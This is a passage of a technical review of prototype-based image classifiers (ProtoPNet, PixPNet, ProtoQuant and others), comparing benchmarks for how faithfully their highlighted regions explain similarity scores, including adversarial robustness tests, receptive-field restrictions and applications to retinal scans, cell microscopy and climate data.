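Despite these problems, the scores are still used. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, where the exact location of each part is known. *OPAL* (2026) reports a consistency of 50.5% and a stability of 75.9% on CUB, second on both measures among the networks it compares. It notes that LucidPPN, the most consistent network, may score higher because it was trained with masks of the bird's parts. Such training teaches a network where its prototypes should land, which is what the consistency score measures.

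A prototype can highlight the correct part in every image and still depend on something else. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this in *Keeping Parts Honest* on networks with vision transformer backbones, in which all image patches exchange information. They replaced a part's pixels with the mean colour and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained.

| Network | Consistency | Evidence left after removing the part |
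|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone | 2.5% | 83.7% |
| Part-based transformer by Zhu and colleagues | 63.0% | 85.6% |
| IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues' network | 67.8% | 5.9% |

The first two networks in the table differ by 60 points in consistency but retain almost the same share of the evidence when the part disappears. IsoPartFormer is only slightly more consistent than the transformer by Zhu and colleagues, but it loses nearly all the evidence because it encodes each part without access to the others.

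## Influence from outside the highlighted region

The deletion test blacks out the pixels that a visualisation marks as important. Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark on the opposite test, which leaves the highlighted region alone and changes the pixels around it. If the region contained everything the similarity score depends on, the score would stay the same. In one of their examples, altering the background in the upper left of a photograph moves the highlighted region.

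They call this dependence spatial misalignment. Let s(x) be a prototype's similarity map for a photograph x, and let x̄ be any version of the photograph that differs from x only outside the highlighted region. The misalignment is the largest change in the map that any such x̄ can produce:

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

The double bars combine the differences in all the cells into one number. The highlighted region here is the top 10% of the enlarged map. If Δ is 0, nothing outside the region can affect the map.

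This definition is too strict, because the map also includes cells outside the region, which should change when their own pixels do. Even if every cell depended only on its own 32×32 block, painting over a distant branch would change the similarity of the branch's cell, so Δ would be above 0 although the highlighted region was perfectly faithful. Only the winning cell's score needs to stay the same, and the benchmark measures that score separately.

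### Searching for a damaging change

Nobody can try every possible change to a photograph, so the benchmark searches for one that lowers the score:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score in the photograph.
2. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map.
3. Compute how the score responds to each pixel outside the rectangle, and shift those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
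4. Repeat this 40 times, with a maximum change of 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.

The method, projected gradient descent, is a standard way of making adversarial images, which are images altered to make a network fail. It may miss the most damaging change, so the worst case is at least as bad as its results.

The rectangle also protects more pixels from the attack than the definition does. When a similarity map has two distant peaks, the rectangle can cover half the photograph and leave little to attack. A network with scattered similarity maps can therefore seem more robust than it is.

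Sacha and colleagues use four measures to compare the original and altered photographs. Below, b is the rectangle, g is the prototype's similarity score, and r is the number of higher-scoring prototypes from other classes.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Location change (PLC) | 1 − average of (area shared by b(x) and b(x̄)) / (area covered by either) |
| Activation change (PAC) | average of (g(x) − g(x̄)) / g(x) |
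| Rank change (PRC) | average of r(x̄) − r(x) |
| Accuracy change (AC) | accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered photographs |

If the rectangle is 71×71 pixels and moves one cell (32 pixels) to the right, the old and new rectangles share a strip 39 pixels wide and together span 103 pixels. The location change is therefore 1 − 39/103, or 62%. If the score falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25%. If 12 prototypes of other species now score higher than this one, the rank change is 12.

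Activation change is the clearest measure of misalignment, because even a perfectly aligned network could lose accuracy and have its prototypes change rank under the attack. The attack alters everything outside one prototype's rectangle. If that prototype matches the head, the altered pixels may include the wings and tail. A tail prototype should then lose some of its score, because its own region has changed.

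### Results on bird photographs

Sacha and colleagues tested four networks, all with a ResNet34 backbone, on the CUB test photographs. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
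| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

The score of ProtoPNet's best-matching prototype fell by almost a quarter, although the attack changed no pixels inside the prototype's rectangle. The location change of 24.0% would result if a 71×71-pixel rectangle moved sideways by about 10 pixels in every photograph, or by a whole cell in about two out of five.

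ProtoTree lost 12.1 percentage points of accuracy and ProtoPNet lost 8.2, although Sacha and colleagues describe ProtoPNet as the most vulnerable network on every measure except location. ProtoTree's rank change is also worse than it looks, because it has only about 200 prototypes that could overtake the attacked one, while ProtoPNet has about 2,000.

Like the ratios in the deletion test, the activation changes are not fully comparable because the networks convert distance into similarity differently.

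The similarity formula may also explain why TesNet is so robust. TesNet projects each cell's vector onto the prototype's vector, whereas ProtoPNet uses the distance between them. TesNet also has two loss terms of its own that keep its prototypes distinct, but when Sacha and colleagues trained it without either term, the activation change fell further, to 1.6%. They concluded by elimination that the projection is probably responsible, but they did not test whether adding it to ProtoPNet would make that model equally robust.

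The activation change also depends on the backbone. With VGG16, ProtoPNet's was only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG16's smaller receptive field. ProtoPNet's accuracy still fell from 71.0% to 64.9%.

### Alignment loss and random masking

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training that reduce the influence of outside pixels. The first is an alignment loss, which requires passing each training photograph through the network twice:

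1. Process the full photograph and choose a random prototype of the correct class.
2. Black out everything except the top 10% of the prototype's enlarged similarity map.
3. Process the masked photograph and compute the same prototype's similarity map again.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between the two maps, ‖s − s̄‖, multiplied by a weight λ.

If the score depends on pixels that the mask hides, the maps will differ and the penalty will be high. The second pass increases training time by about 40% on average.

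The alignment loss does not favour the bird over the background. If the highlighted region is on a branch, the masked photograph shows only the branch, and the network can reduce this loss by learning to recognise the branch. The region would then be more faithful, but its object overlap would not improve.

The other change, masking augmentation, hides random parts of the training photographs. Half of the photographs receive between one and six rectangles, each 10% to 50% as wide and as tall as the photograph. The software fills each rectangle with grey or with random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels. A network can't rely on distant context if that context is often missing. Masking adds almost no training time.

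The table shows what each change did for ProtoPNet on CUB.

| Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| Alignment loss, λ = 10 | 18.3% | 2.9% | 4.8 | 73.3% → 66.5% |
| Random masking | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 78.6% → 77.0% |
| Both, λ = 10 | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |

The combination gave the lowest activation change, but random masking alone is arguably the better choice. It reduced the activation change to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2.2 points. The network with random masking alone was more accurate under attack than the original ProtoPNet was without an attack.

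The alignment loss alone nearly eliminated the activation change, yet accuracy under attack fell slightly. Similarly, on Stanford Cars, the loss reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 28.4% to 1.7%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 78.1% to 78.5%.

This may be because the loss made the scores more alike. A network can reduce the difference between two maps by making all its similarities vary less, without becoming any more local. On the cars, the attacked prototype's score fell by only 1.7%, but an average of 8.4 prototypes from other classes overtook it. In the original network, its score fell by 28.4% and an average of 6.4 overtook it. A 1.7% drop can have such an effect only if the scores are close together. Activation change can therefore improve without a corresponding improvement in the classifier.

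Random masking alone did not work for ProtoPNet on the car dataset. It left the model's activation change at 28.3%, although it reduced TesNet's from 1.8% to 0.1%. ProtoPNet needed both changes to training, which together brought its activation change down to 1.3% and kept its accuracy under attack at 86.4%.

On the bird images, TesNet did best with masking alone, which cut its activation change from 3.4% to 0.1%. ProtoTree's activation change fell from 6.5% to 1.7% with masking and an alignment loss of weight 1. Raising that weight to 10 reduced ProtoTree's ordinary accuracy by about ten points.

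ProtoPool hardly improved. In its best version, the activation change fell from 11.2% to 8.4% and the location change from 31.8% to 30.0%. Sacha and colleagues suggest that the cause is ProtoPool's focal similarity, which subtracts the average of the similarity map from its maximum. If the benchmark attacks this score, training can't remove the outside influence because the average includes every cell. Raising the similarity of cells far from the bird lowers the score, even if each cell depends only on its own pixels.

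### Worst-case changes and ordinary photographs

The benchmark can be criticised for using adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead a classifier and can fool many of them even when people barely notice the changes. ProtoPNet's activation change of 23.7% shows that pixels outside the region can lower the score, but those pixels may contribute much less in an ordinary photograph.

A permitted change of 0.4 can turn a mid-grey pixel nearly white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it is only about 9% of the range if the limit applies after the usual standardisation for ImageNet backbones.

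Sacha and colleagues do not report the effect of the same attack inside the rectangle, which would be a useful control. The 23.7% loss from attacking outside it would be fairly modest if the inside attack removed nearly all of the score, but if the inside attack removed only 30%, the outside would matter almost as much as the inside.

The control is needed because a score that barely responds to changes anywhere will have a low activation change, however badly placed its highlighted region is. ProtoTree may be an example. Its activation change of 6.5% suggests that the surroundings have little influence, but in the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, blacking out the pixels highlighted by upsampling also lowered a ProtoTree score on birds by only about 5%. The two experiments used different backbones and altered the images in different ways, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

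The deletion test does not use adversarial changes, so it also provides separate evidence that pixels outside the highlighted region contribute to ProtoTree's scores. There is weaker evidence that ProtoPNet relies heavily on such pixels in ordinary photographs.

The objection matters less when someone needs assurance that nothing outside the region can affect a score, because a single outside change that affects it is a counterexample, however unusual the change is. Training can reduce the influence but does not rule it out, so some networks restrict the input each cell can receive. For example, *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks to give the network separate image parts.

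### Separating the drawn region from the similarity map

Location change mixes two problems, because a rectangle can move even when the winning cell does not. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* therefore uses separate measures for the drawn region and the similarity map. It reuses Sacha and colleagues' abbreviations PLC and PAC with different meanings.

| Measure | What it compares before and after the change | Name in Sacha and colleagues' benchmark |
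|---|---|---|
| VLC | Position of the rectangle around the drawn region | PLC |
| VAC | Pixel values of the attribution map, regardless of their position | None |
| PLC | Position of the winning cell, in rows plus columns moved | None |
| PSC | Similarity score | PAC |
| PALC | Which cells lie in the upper half of the map's range | None |
| PAC | Similarities of all the cells | None |

If the winning cell moves from row 2, column 6 to row 3, column 5, the new PLC is 2. If the winning cell stays in place and only the rectangle moves, PLC is 0 and VLC is above 0.

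The evaluation also differs from the original benchmark in two ways that bear on the objection about worst-case changes. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, rather than changes optimised to lower the score. It also uses PRP to draw the region, keeping the top 5% of pixels, so it tests a visualisation that takes the backbone into account. It covers the five highest-scoring prototypes in each CUB photograph, and all the networks have a ResNet50 backbone and a 7×7 grid.

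PRP's regions were most reliable for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet and then ProtoPool. The winning location varied more in ProtoPNet than in PIP-Net, and according to the evaluation, ProtoPNet's prototypes depend on wider areas than PRP captures. Outside influence can therefore occur without adversarial changes or upsampling. The size of the effect is unclear because the results appear only in a chart with normalised axes.

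The 5% cut may account for some of the error. PRP assigns some relevance to pixels throughout the receptive field, but the cut discards most of them, so a rectangle around the rest could miss relevant pixels even if the full PRP map were accurate.

### ProtoQuant's scores

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest scores on the benchmark. Its network keeps a pretrained backbone fixed and learns a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes. It compares each cell with every prototype by the angle between their vectors and, as in PIP-Net, uses a softmax to turn the results into probabilities. A prototype's score is its highest probability across all cells.

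ProtoQuant was tested on CUB with a convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and a vision transformer, DeiT-Small. It was compared with two other prototype networks, InfoDisent and ProtoViT. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduced ProtoViT and also tested it on CUB.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
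|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.9% → 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.3% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.2% → 84.9% |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | 21.7% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.4% → 82.8% |
| InfoDisent, vision transformer | 0.4% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.7% → 67.2% |

ProtoQuant's predictions were very stable, and its transformer version lost only 0.35 points of accuracy. This is good evidence that the classifier resists the attack, but weaker evidence that its scores are local.

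The softmax can hide changes in similarity. Suppose there are only two prototypes, and a cell's cosine similarity is 0.9 to one and 0.3 to the other. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives the better match a probability of 0.998. If an attack reduces that similarity of 0.9 to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.993, so an 11% drop in similarity lowers the probability by only 0.4%. Because the softmax is so flat here, the attack also has very little gradient to follow, and its search may fail even when a damaging change exists.

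InfoDisent's results show why no single measure should be read alone. Its best prototype kept almost the same score and location, but the network lost 16.5 points of accuracy. In ProtoQuant's transformer version, by contrast, the highlighted region moved by 20.3% while the score and predictions barely changed. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to inaccurate visualisation, which is plausible because the rectangle also depends on cells that do not affect the score.

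ProtoQuant's advantage over the older networks may come partly from its newer backbones, since Sacha and colleagues used ResNet34. The *ProtoQuant* paper also lists ProtoTree's activation change as 23.7%, which is ProtoPNet's result. The original figure for ProtoTree is 6.5%.

A stable prototype does not necessarily represent a single body part. ProtoQuant's part purity on the CUB test photographs was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46.

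### Guarantees about cells

The benchmark can find a damaging change, but it can't prove that none exists. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) develops explanations that come with a proof of a different property. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's cells and prototypes such that every image for which those facts hold must receive the same prediction.

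They illustrate the need for this with a classifier of two penguin species and five prototypes. Its weights and the scores for one photograph are:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. An explanation based only on the best match would be that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. If the emperor beak scored 6 and the neck patch 7, the emperor would win by 137 to 115, but the explanation would be the same because the royal beak would still be the best match.

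To find a sufficient explanation, the algorithm adds prototypes from the highest score to the lowest. Each omitted prototype could have any score between 0 and the lowest score already included. The algorithm gives the omitted prototypes the scores in this range that most favour the rival class, and stops when the predicted class still wins.

With only the royal beak included, the other scores could be as high as 8, and the emperor could win. Adding the neck patch fixes its score at 3 and limits the remaining scores to at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. The royal penguin then still wins by 95 to 81, so the royal beak and neck patch are sufficient.

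On CUB, a sufficient explanation for ProtoPNet contained an average of 239 prototypes (217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones), but ProtoPNet usually shows only ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading in this sense. The averages alone do not establish this for every dataset, because correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed an average of 12.3 prototypes, and many of them may have needed ten or fewer.

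The number depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks with other similarity formulas. On CUB, the average was 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, which leaves fewer ways for an omitted prototype to change the answer.

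Another type of explanation uses the distances between individual cells and prototypes. If a cell is 1 unit from prototype A, and A is 5 units from prototype B, the cell must be between 4 and 6 units from B. One known distance therefore limits many others. In the 2025 experiments on CUB, these explanations contained an average of 671 pairs of cells and prototypes for correct predictions. For wrong predictions, they needed all 98,000 pairs that ProtoPNet compares for a photograph.

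All of these guarantees take the backbone's output as given. An explanation may give the distance from the cell in row 2, column 6 to a head prototype, but it does not establish which pixels determined the cell's vector. That cell's receptive field is 212 pixels wide in VGG16 and covers the whole photograph in ResNet50. If changing pixels outside the highlighted region changes the cell's vector, the stated distance no longer holds and the guarantee does not apply.

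A guarantee about the highlighted region would require a proof that no change outside it could move the relevant cells far enough to alter the result. Formal methods for pixels exist, but they rely on automated provers to solve problems that are generally NP-complete. Their running time can grow so quickly with network size that they become impractical for realistic image classifiers. Soria and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning only about the cells.

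## Networks with a restricted receptive field

A small receptive field guarantees, without a formal proof, that only pixels in a small region can affect a cell's vector. If the field is 76 pixels wide, no change outside that square can alter the vector. Carmichael and colleagues use this guarantee in PixPNet, the Pixel-grounded Prototypical Part Network. They cut the backbone short to keep the receptive field small, and they show each match as the receptive field of its cell.

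### Painting scores over receptive fields

PixPNet's mapping relies on a record of which pixels feed into each cell. The FunctionalRF algorithm stores this record as ranges of rows and columns. For a 5×5 filter centred on row 3, column 3 of the photograph, it combines 25 pixels into one range, rows 1 to 5 and columns 1 to 5. It merges fields that together form a larger rectangle and keeps the others separate. The result is exact even for networks with several paths, because the algorithm doesn't assume that the paths share a centre.

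To show a single match, PixPNet marks the whole receptive field of the winning cell. To make a heat map, it paints every cell's similarity over that cell's field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. Suppose three cells in a row have these fields and scores:

| Cell | Pixels in its field | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 to 9 | 2 |

Pixels 1 and 2 get the value 1, pixels 3 to 7 get 4, and pixels 8 and 9 get 2. The brightest area is exactly the field of B, the winning cell, so the picture needs no percentile cut. Carmichael and colleagues take the maximum because the classifier also does. An average would give pixel 5 only 2.33, even though B's score of 4 can depend entirely on that pixel.

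All the pixels in B's field now have the same score. To rank them, Carmichael and colleagues multiply each score by a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the field, since central pixels usually matter more. They set the curve's standard deviation to the larger side of the field, which makes the curve very flat. In a square field, the weight is 88% of its peak at the middle of an edge and 78% in a corner. For VGG16's central cell, the standard deviation is 212 pixels, compared with the rough estimate of 28 pixels for its effective receptive field.

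The algorithm also centres the curve on the part of the field inside the photograph. For a corner cell in VGG16, this puts the peak 45 pixels too far from each of the two nearest edges. If every field covers the whole photograph, every heat map brightens towards the middle, regardless of the prototype.

### Where to cut the backbone

Carmichael and colleagues looked for a "Goldilocks" zone, in which the receptive field is small enough to show a part and large enough to classify well. They truncated each of 21 pretrained networks at several layers and attached a simple classifier to each truncated version. They trained these for ten epochs on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and kept each version unless another had both a smaller receptive field and higher accuracy. The ranking stayed mostly the same when they used the selected backbones in PixPNet on birds and cars.

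The table shows PixPNet's results on uncropped CUB photographs.

| Backbone | Cut after | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Fourth pooling layer | 8.31% | 72.9% |
| VGG13 | Fourth pooling layer | 9.69% | 75.3% |
| VGG16 | Fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG19 | Fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG13 | Fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | Fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
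| VGG19 | Fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | Third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Reducing the receptive field from 100% to 9.69% lowers accuracy by a moderate 6.4 percentage points. VGG13's 75.3% is close to the best result that Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet on full photographs, 75.7%. The comparison may even be unfair to PixPNet, because Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, while they set aside separate photographs for this purpose.

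An earlier cut leaves fewer layers as well as a smaller field, so the rows differ in both. A ResNet18 cut after its second stage has a mean field of 15.4%, almost the same as VGG16's 15.7%, but its accuracy was only 57.2%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on which network is cut.

Unlike ProtoPNet, PixPNet also measures similarity by angle and computes each class score as the unweighted sum of the similarities to that class's ten prototypes. An explanation of one class score therefore consists of ten numbers, compared with 4,000 for ProtoPNet's full last layer.

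### When a receptive field is too large to be a part

Carmichael and colleagues require that "prototypes must localize to object parts", and they describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that meets this requirement. They include all its versions, even the ResNeXt version with a 100% receptive field. Yet they criticise earlier networks for localising to the full image because their receptive fields cover all of it, and the ResNeXt version fails by the same standard.

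The VGG16 version with a 52.5% receptive field is hardly better, because a user could not tell from so large a region whether the prototype represents a head or a wing.

The claim is much more reasonable for VGG13 cut after the fourth pooling layer. Its receptive field is 76×76 pixels, or 11.5% of the photograph, and smaller at the edges. A field of 5,776 pixels can still hold more than one part, because the average bird in an uncropped CUB photograph covers only about 6,000 pixels. In training, Carmichael and colleagues enlarged the photographs before cropping them, which made the birds bigger relative to the field.

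The networks that localise best are less accurate than the others. The most accurate version of PixPNet does not have part-sized regions.

### Restoring pixels to a random image

To compare ways of drawing similarity maps, Carmichael and colleagues repeated Gautam and colleagues' restoration test, which copies a photograph's pixels into a random image in the order ranked by a map. They measured the recovery of the similarity score by the area under the curve, scaled so that 0 is the random image's score and 1 is the original score, and by the percentage of pixels needed to recover the original score in full.

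In the table, the area is on the left (higher is better) and the percentage is on the right (lower is better). PRP's code supports only ResNets, so the VGG networks have no PRP results.

| Backbone | PixPNet's mapping | Upsampling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 0.97 / 13.0% | 0.88 / 84.1% | – |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 0.90 / 32.0% | 0.82 / 55.5% | – |
| ResNet18, second stage | 0.98 / 4.1% | 0.88 / 96.8% | 0.95 / 25.4% |
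| ResNet50, third stage | 0.58 / 72.8% | 0.42 / 97.8% | 0.34 / 100% |

PixPNet's mapping did better than upsampling on both measures for all ten backbones in the experiment, which is good evidence that it ranks pixels more sensibly. The difference in area is a fairer measure of the improvement than the difference in pixels needed for full recovery. With VGG13, upsampling needed 84.1% of the pixels for full recovery, but its area of 0.88 means that most of the score returned early. The last few pixels at the edge of the receptive field probably lay under low-scoring cells, so upsampling ranked them late.

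Restoring the winning cell's whole field must restore its original score, which for VGG13 should take at most 11.5% of the pixels. PixPNet's mapping needed 13.0%, probably because the bell curve lowers the weights in the corners of the winning field to 78%. The centre of a neighbouring field with a similar score can then rank higher than those corners.

### One network with two consistency scores

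The consistency score measures how often a prototype's marked region contains the same body part. Carmichael and colleagues computed it twice for each trained network, once with their own mapping and once with upsampling. The prototypes, similarity scores and predictions were the same both times.

| Backbone | PixPNet's mapping | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 66.9% | 48.1% |
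| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 69.5% | 44.1% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Wide ResNet50, third stage | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| ResNet50, third stage | 47.9% | 53.5% |

For VGG16, a quarter of the prototypes changed from inconsistent to consistent when only the mapping changed. Whether a statement such as "this prototype detects the crown" is true can therefore depend on which mapping is used.

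The 80% cut-off makes the score especially sensitive to small shifts of the 72×72-pixel box. Most prototypes matched their best part 60% to 80% of the time, as Carmichael and colleagues noticed, so a small shift can raise many of them above the cut-off.

A higher score does not prove that the new position is right either. Carmichael and colleagues centre the box on the midpoint of the marked region. In VGG16, clipping at the image edges keeps the fields' midpoints between 60.5 and 162.5 pixels from the left, while the cells' centres range from 15.5 to 207.5. The boxes therefore move towards the middle of the photograph, where the bird usually is. This shift cannot fully explain the higher scores, because VGG19's larger fields pull the boxes inwards even more, yet its score rises by only 1.8 points. In VGG13, where clipping affects only the outermost cells, the improvement more likely comes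 from ignoring stray peaks.

PixPNet's scores are also not comparable with those that Huang and colleagues published for other networks. Carmichael and colleagues count the left and right wings as one part, do the same for legs and eyes, and leave out photographs in which a part is hidden. Both choices make a high consistency score easier to reach. The published consistency and stability of the ResNeXt, 56.4% and 64.7%, are identical to those of the wide ResNet50, which looks like a copying error.

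### Conflicting results for PRP

Upsampling outperformed PRP on the truncated ResNet50, which conflicts with the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, where PRP outperformed upsampling on every network. The three experiments that compare the two methods differ in many ways.

| | Gautam and colleagues | Xu-Darme and colleagues | Carmichael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet34 | ResNet50 and VGG19 | ResNet18 and ResNet50, both cut short |
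| Similarity | Squared distance | Squared distance | Angle |
| Test | Restore pixels to a random image | Black out pixels | Restore pixels to a random image |
| Score taken from | Best cell anywhere | Original winning cell | Best cell anywhere |
| Better method | PRP | PRP | PRP for ResNet18, upsampling for ResNet50 |

The direction of the test cannot be the only cause, since PRP also won when Gautam and colleagues restored pixels.

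The similarity measure is a more promising explanation. PRP gives the most relevance to the numbers in a cell's vector that are closest to the prototype's, which suits a similarity measure based on distance but not one based on angle. For example, a prototype (1, 3) and a cell (2, 6) point in exactly the same direction, so they match perfectly by angle. But the squared differences are 1 and 9, so PRP's rule would give 90% of the relevance to the first number. Carmichael and colleagues do not mention adapting the rule. Against this explanation, PixPNet's ResNet18 also uses the angle, and PRP beat upsampling there.

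Random images may be part of the problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of an ordinary ResNet50 classifier's score in restoration tests came from images very unlike the training data. In deletion tests, 80% came from images that still resembled it. Restoration therefore rewards maps that quickly turn noise into something the network can process. A compact patch may do this better than PRP's scattered pixels, which remain surrounded by noise.

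Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion changes with the values that replace the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where replacing pixels with zero favours the gradient multiplied by the input, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Xu-Darme and colleagues used only black, so another replacement might have changed their ranking.

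Redundant pixels can also make the two tests disagree. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of a pixel that shows the colour of part of a flag. Adding the pixel to an empty image adds useful information, but deleting it from the full image removes little information because its neighbours have the same colour.

Xu-Darme and colleagues smoothed the PRP maps and tested only the top 2% of pixels in each ranking, whereas Carmichael and colleagues tested the whole ranking. PRP may identify the most important pixels well but order the rest badly.

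None of these differences explains why PRP fails on one truncated ResNet and succeeds on the other. However, every method did badly on this ResNet50. PixPNet's own mapping scored only 0.58, compared with 0.93 on a wide ResNet50 whose mean receptive field is almost identical. The cause therefore seems to be how this network responds to partly random images, and a difference of 0.08 between two poor maps is weak evidence against PRP. Running both tests on the same networks, with the same replacement pixels, would be more informative than another comparison across papers.

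### Attribution inside a receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues object more generally to methods like PRP. They write that attribution within a receptive field is "unverifiable" in two senses, feature additivity and feature selectivity. An additive explanation divides the score among the pixels, while a selective one identifies a set of pixels that is enough to produce it.

The objection is strongest for additive explanations, which divide a score among the pixels. Suppose a score is 6 when two pixels are both present and 0 when either is missing. Removing either pixel lowers the score by 6, but these two losses add up to 12, so they cannot both be shares of the score. Shapley values average each pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be added, which gives each pixel 3. That division follows from a reasonable convention, and no measurement on the network could show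 that it is the true one.

Claims about sets of pixels are easier to check. To test the claim that a patch on the head is enough to produce the score, a researcher can change every pixel outside the patch and see whether the score stays the same. The result depends on what replaces those pixels, and several different sets may pass, but a bad explanation can still fail the test.

Carmichael and colleagues rely on such a test themselves. They report that the bell curve improves their restoration scores, especially for large receptive fields. The curve only ranks pixels by importance within and between fields, so the improvement would be meaningless if such rankings could not be tested.

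Wolf and colleagues likewise tested Shapley values of ProtoPNet's similarity scores by altering pixels in order of importance. By their measure, the Shapley values outperformed ProtoPNet's own explanations by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment. The ratio is probably that large because ProtoPNet's result was close to zero, so it shows that the Shapley values were clearly better but not how accurate they are.

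The word "unverifiable" is therefore too strong. But the receptive field sets a limit that holds for every photograph, which no attribution method does. The limit is more useful when the field is small. A 76-pixel field confines any error in an attribution map to a small square, whereas ResNeXt's field excludes no part of the image, so any localisation has to come from attribution.

### Retinal scans, cells and climate data

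Small receptive fields suit images in which the evidence is small. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) built a prototype network to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. They replaced the usual backbone with BagNet, a convolutional network designed to have small receptive fields. Each cell depends on 33×33 pixels of a 496×496 scan, less than 0.5% of the image.

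When ProtoPNet's percentile box was applied to a network with a restricted receptive field, it still enclosed almost the whole retina because the similarity maps had peaks in many places. Restricting the receptive field does not correct the misleading localisation unless the method for drawing the box also changes.

On 498 test scans, Djoumessi and colleagues' network was 96.8% accurate and ProtoPNet was 99.8% accurate, or about 16 errors compared with one. Most of the extra errors were missed drusen. The small receptive field probably accounts for only a few of the extra errors, since a BagNet without prototypes reached 98.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues say some of their other changes, such as a penalty for similar prototypes, also trade off against accuracy.

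They then masked everything except the five best-matching patches for each of the ten prototypes, leaving at most 22% of a scan visible. The area under the ROC curve for separating healthy from diseased scans was 0.992 both before and after masking. When they also masked the patches matching a disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average. The displayed patches were thus sufficient for the classification and important to it.

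In cell microscopy, the relevant feature may be a texture with no clear outline. In *Delving into the Explainability of Prototype-Based CNN for Biological Cell Analysis* (2024), Blanchard, Delézay and colleagues compared cells from the blood-brain barrier with and without exposure to TNF-α, an inflammatory protein. They wanted to discover how the exposed cells differed, so they used the classifier mainly to find typical structures.

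One study compared DenseNet-121, whose receptive field is larger than the images used, with VGG-11, whose field is 150×150 pixels. Accuracy was 83.9% with DenseNet and 77.5% with VGG. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because a box the size of VGG's field, centred on the best match, showed a single texture, whereas ProtoPNet's percentile box contained nearly the whole cell.

The accuracies are hard to interpret because each cell was labelled according to its culture well, and some exposed cells do not react. Later, fixing the last layer's weights at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the other class raised accuracy to 89.8%, a larger gain than DenseNet's wider receptive field had given. To interpret a prototype, Blanchard and colleagues placed its 20 closest patches side by side. These mosaics showed fairly uniform, low-contrast filaments in untreated cells and a grainier,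 higher-contrast texture in treated ones.

Networks for geospatial data can also restrict a similarity score to one input channel. These channels hold separate physical variables, such as wind speed at two altitudes, whereas a photograph's channels hold red, green and blue. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) processes each channel separately and gives it its own prototypes. A wind prototype's similarity score therefore cannot depend on cloud cover, even at the same location.

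They display each prototype as its receptive field, which they find with a brute-force "ping" method from earlier climate research. Upsampling would help little, because their grids have only 2×2 or 2×5 cells.

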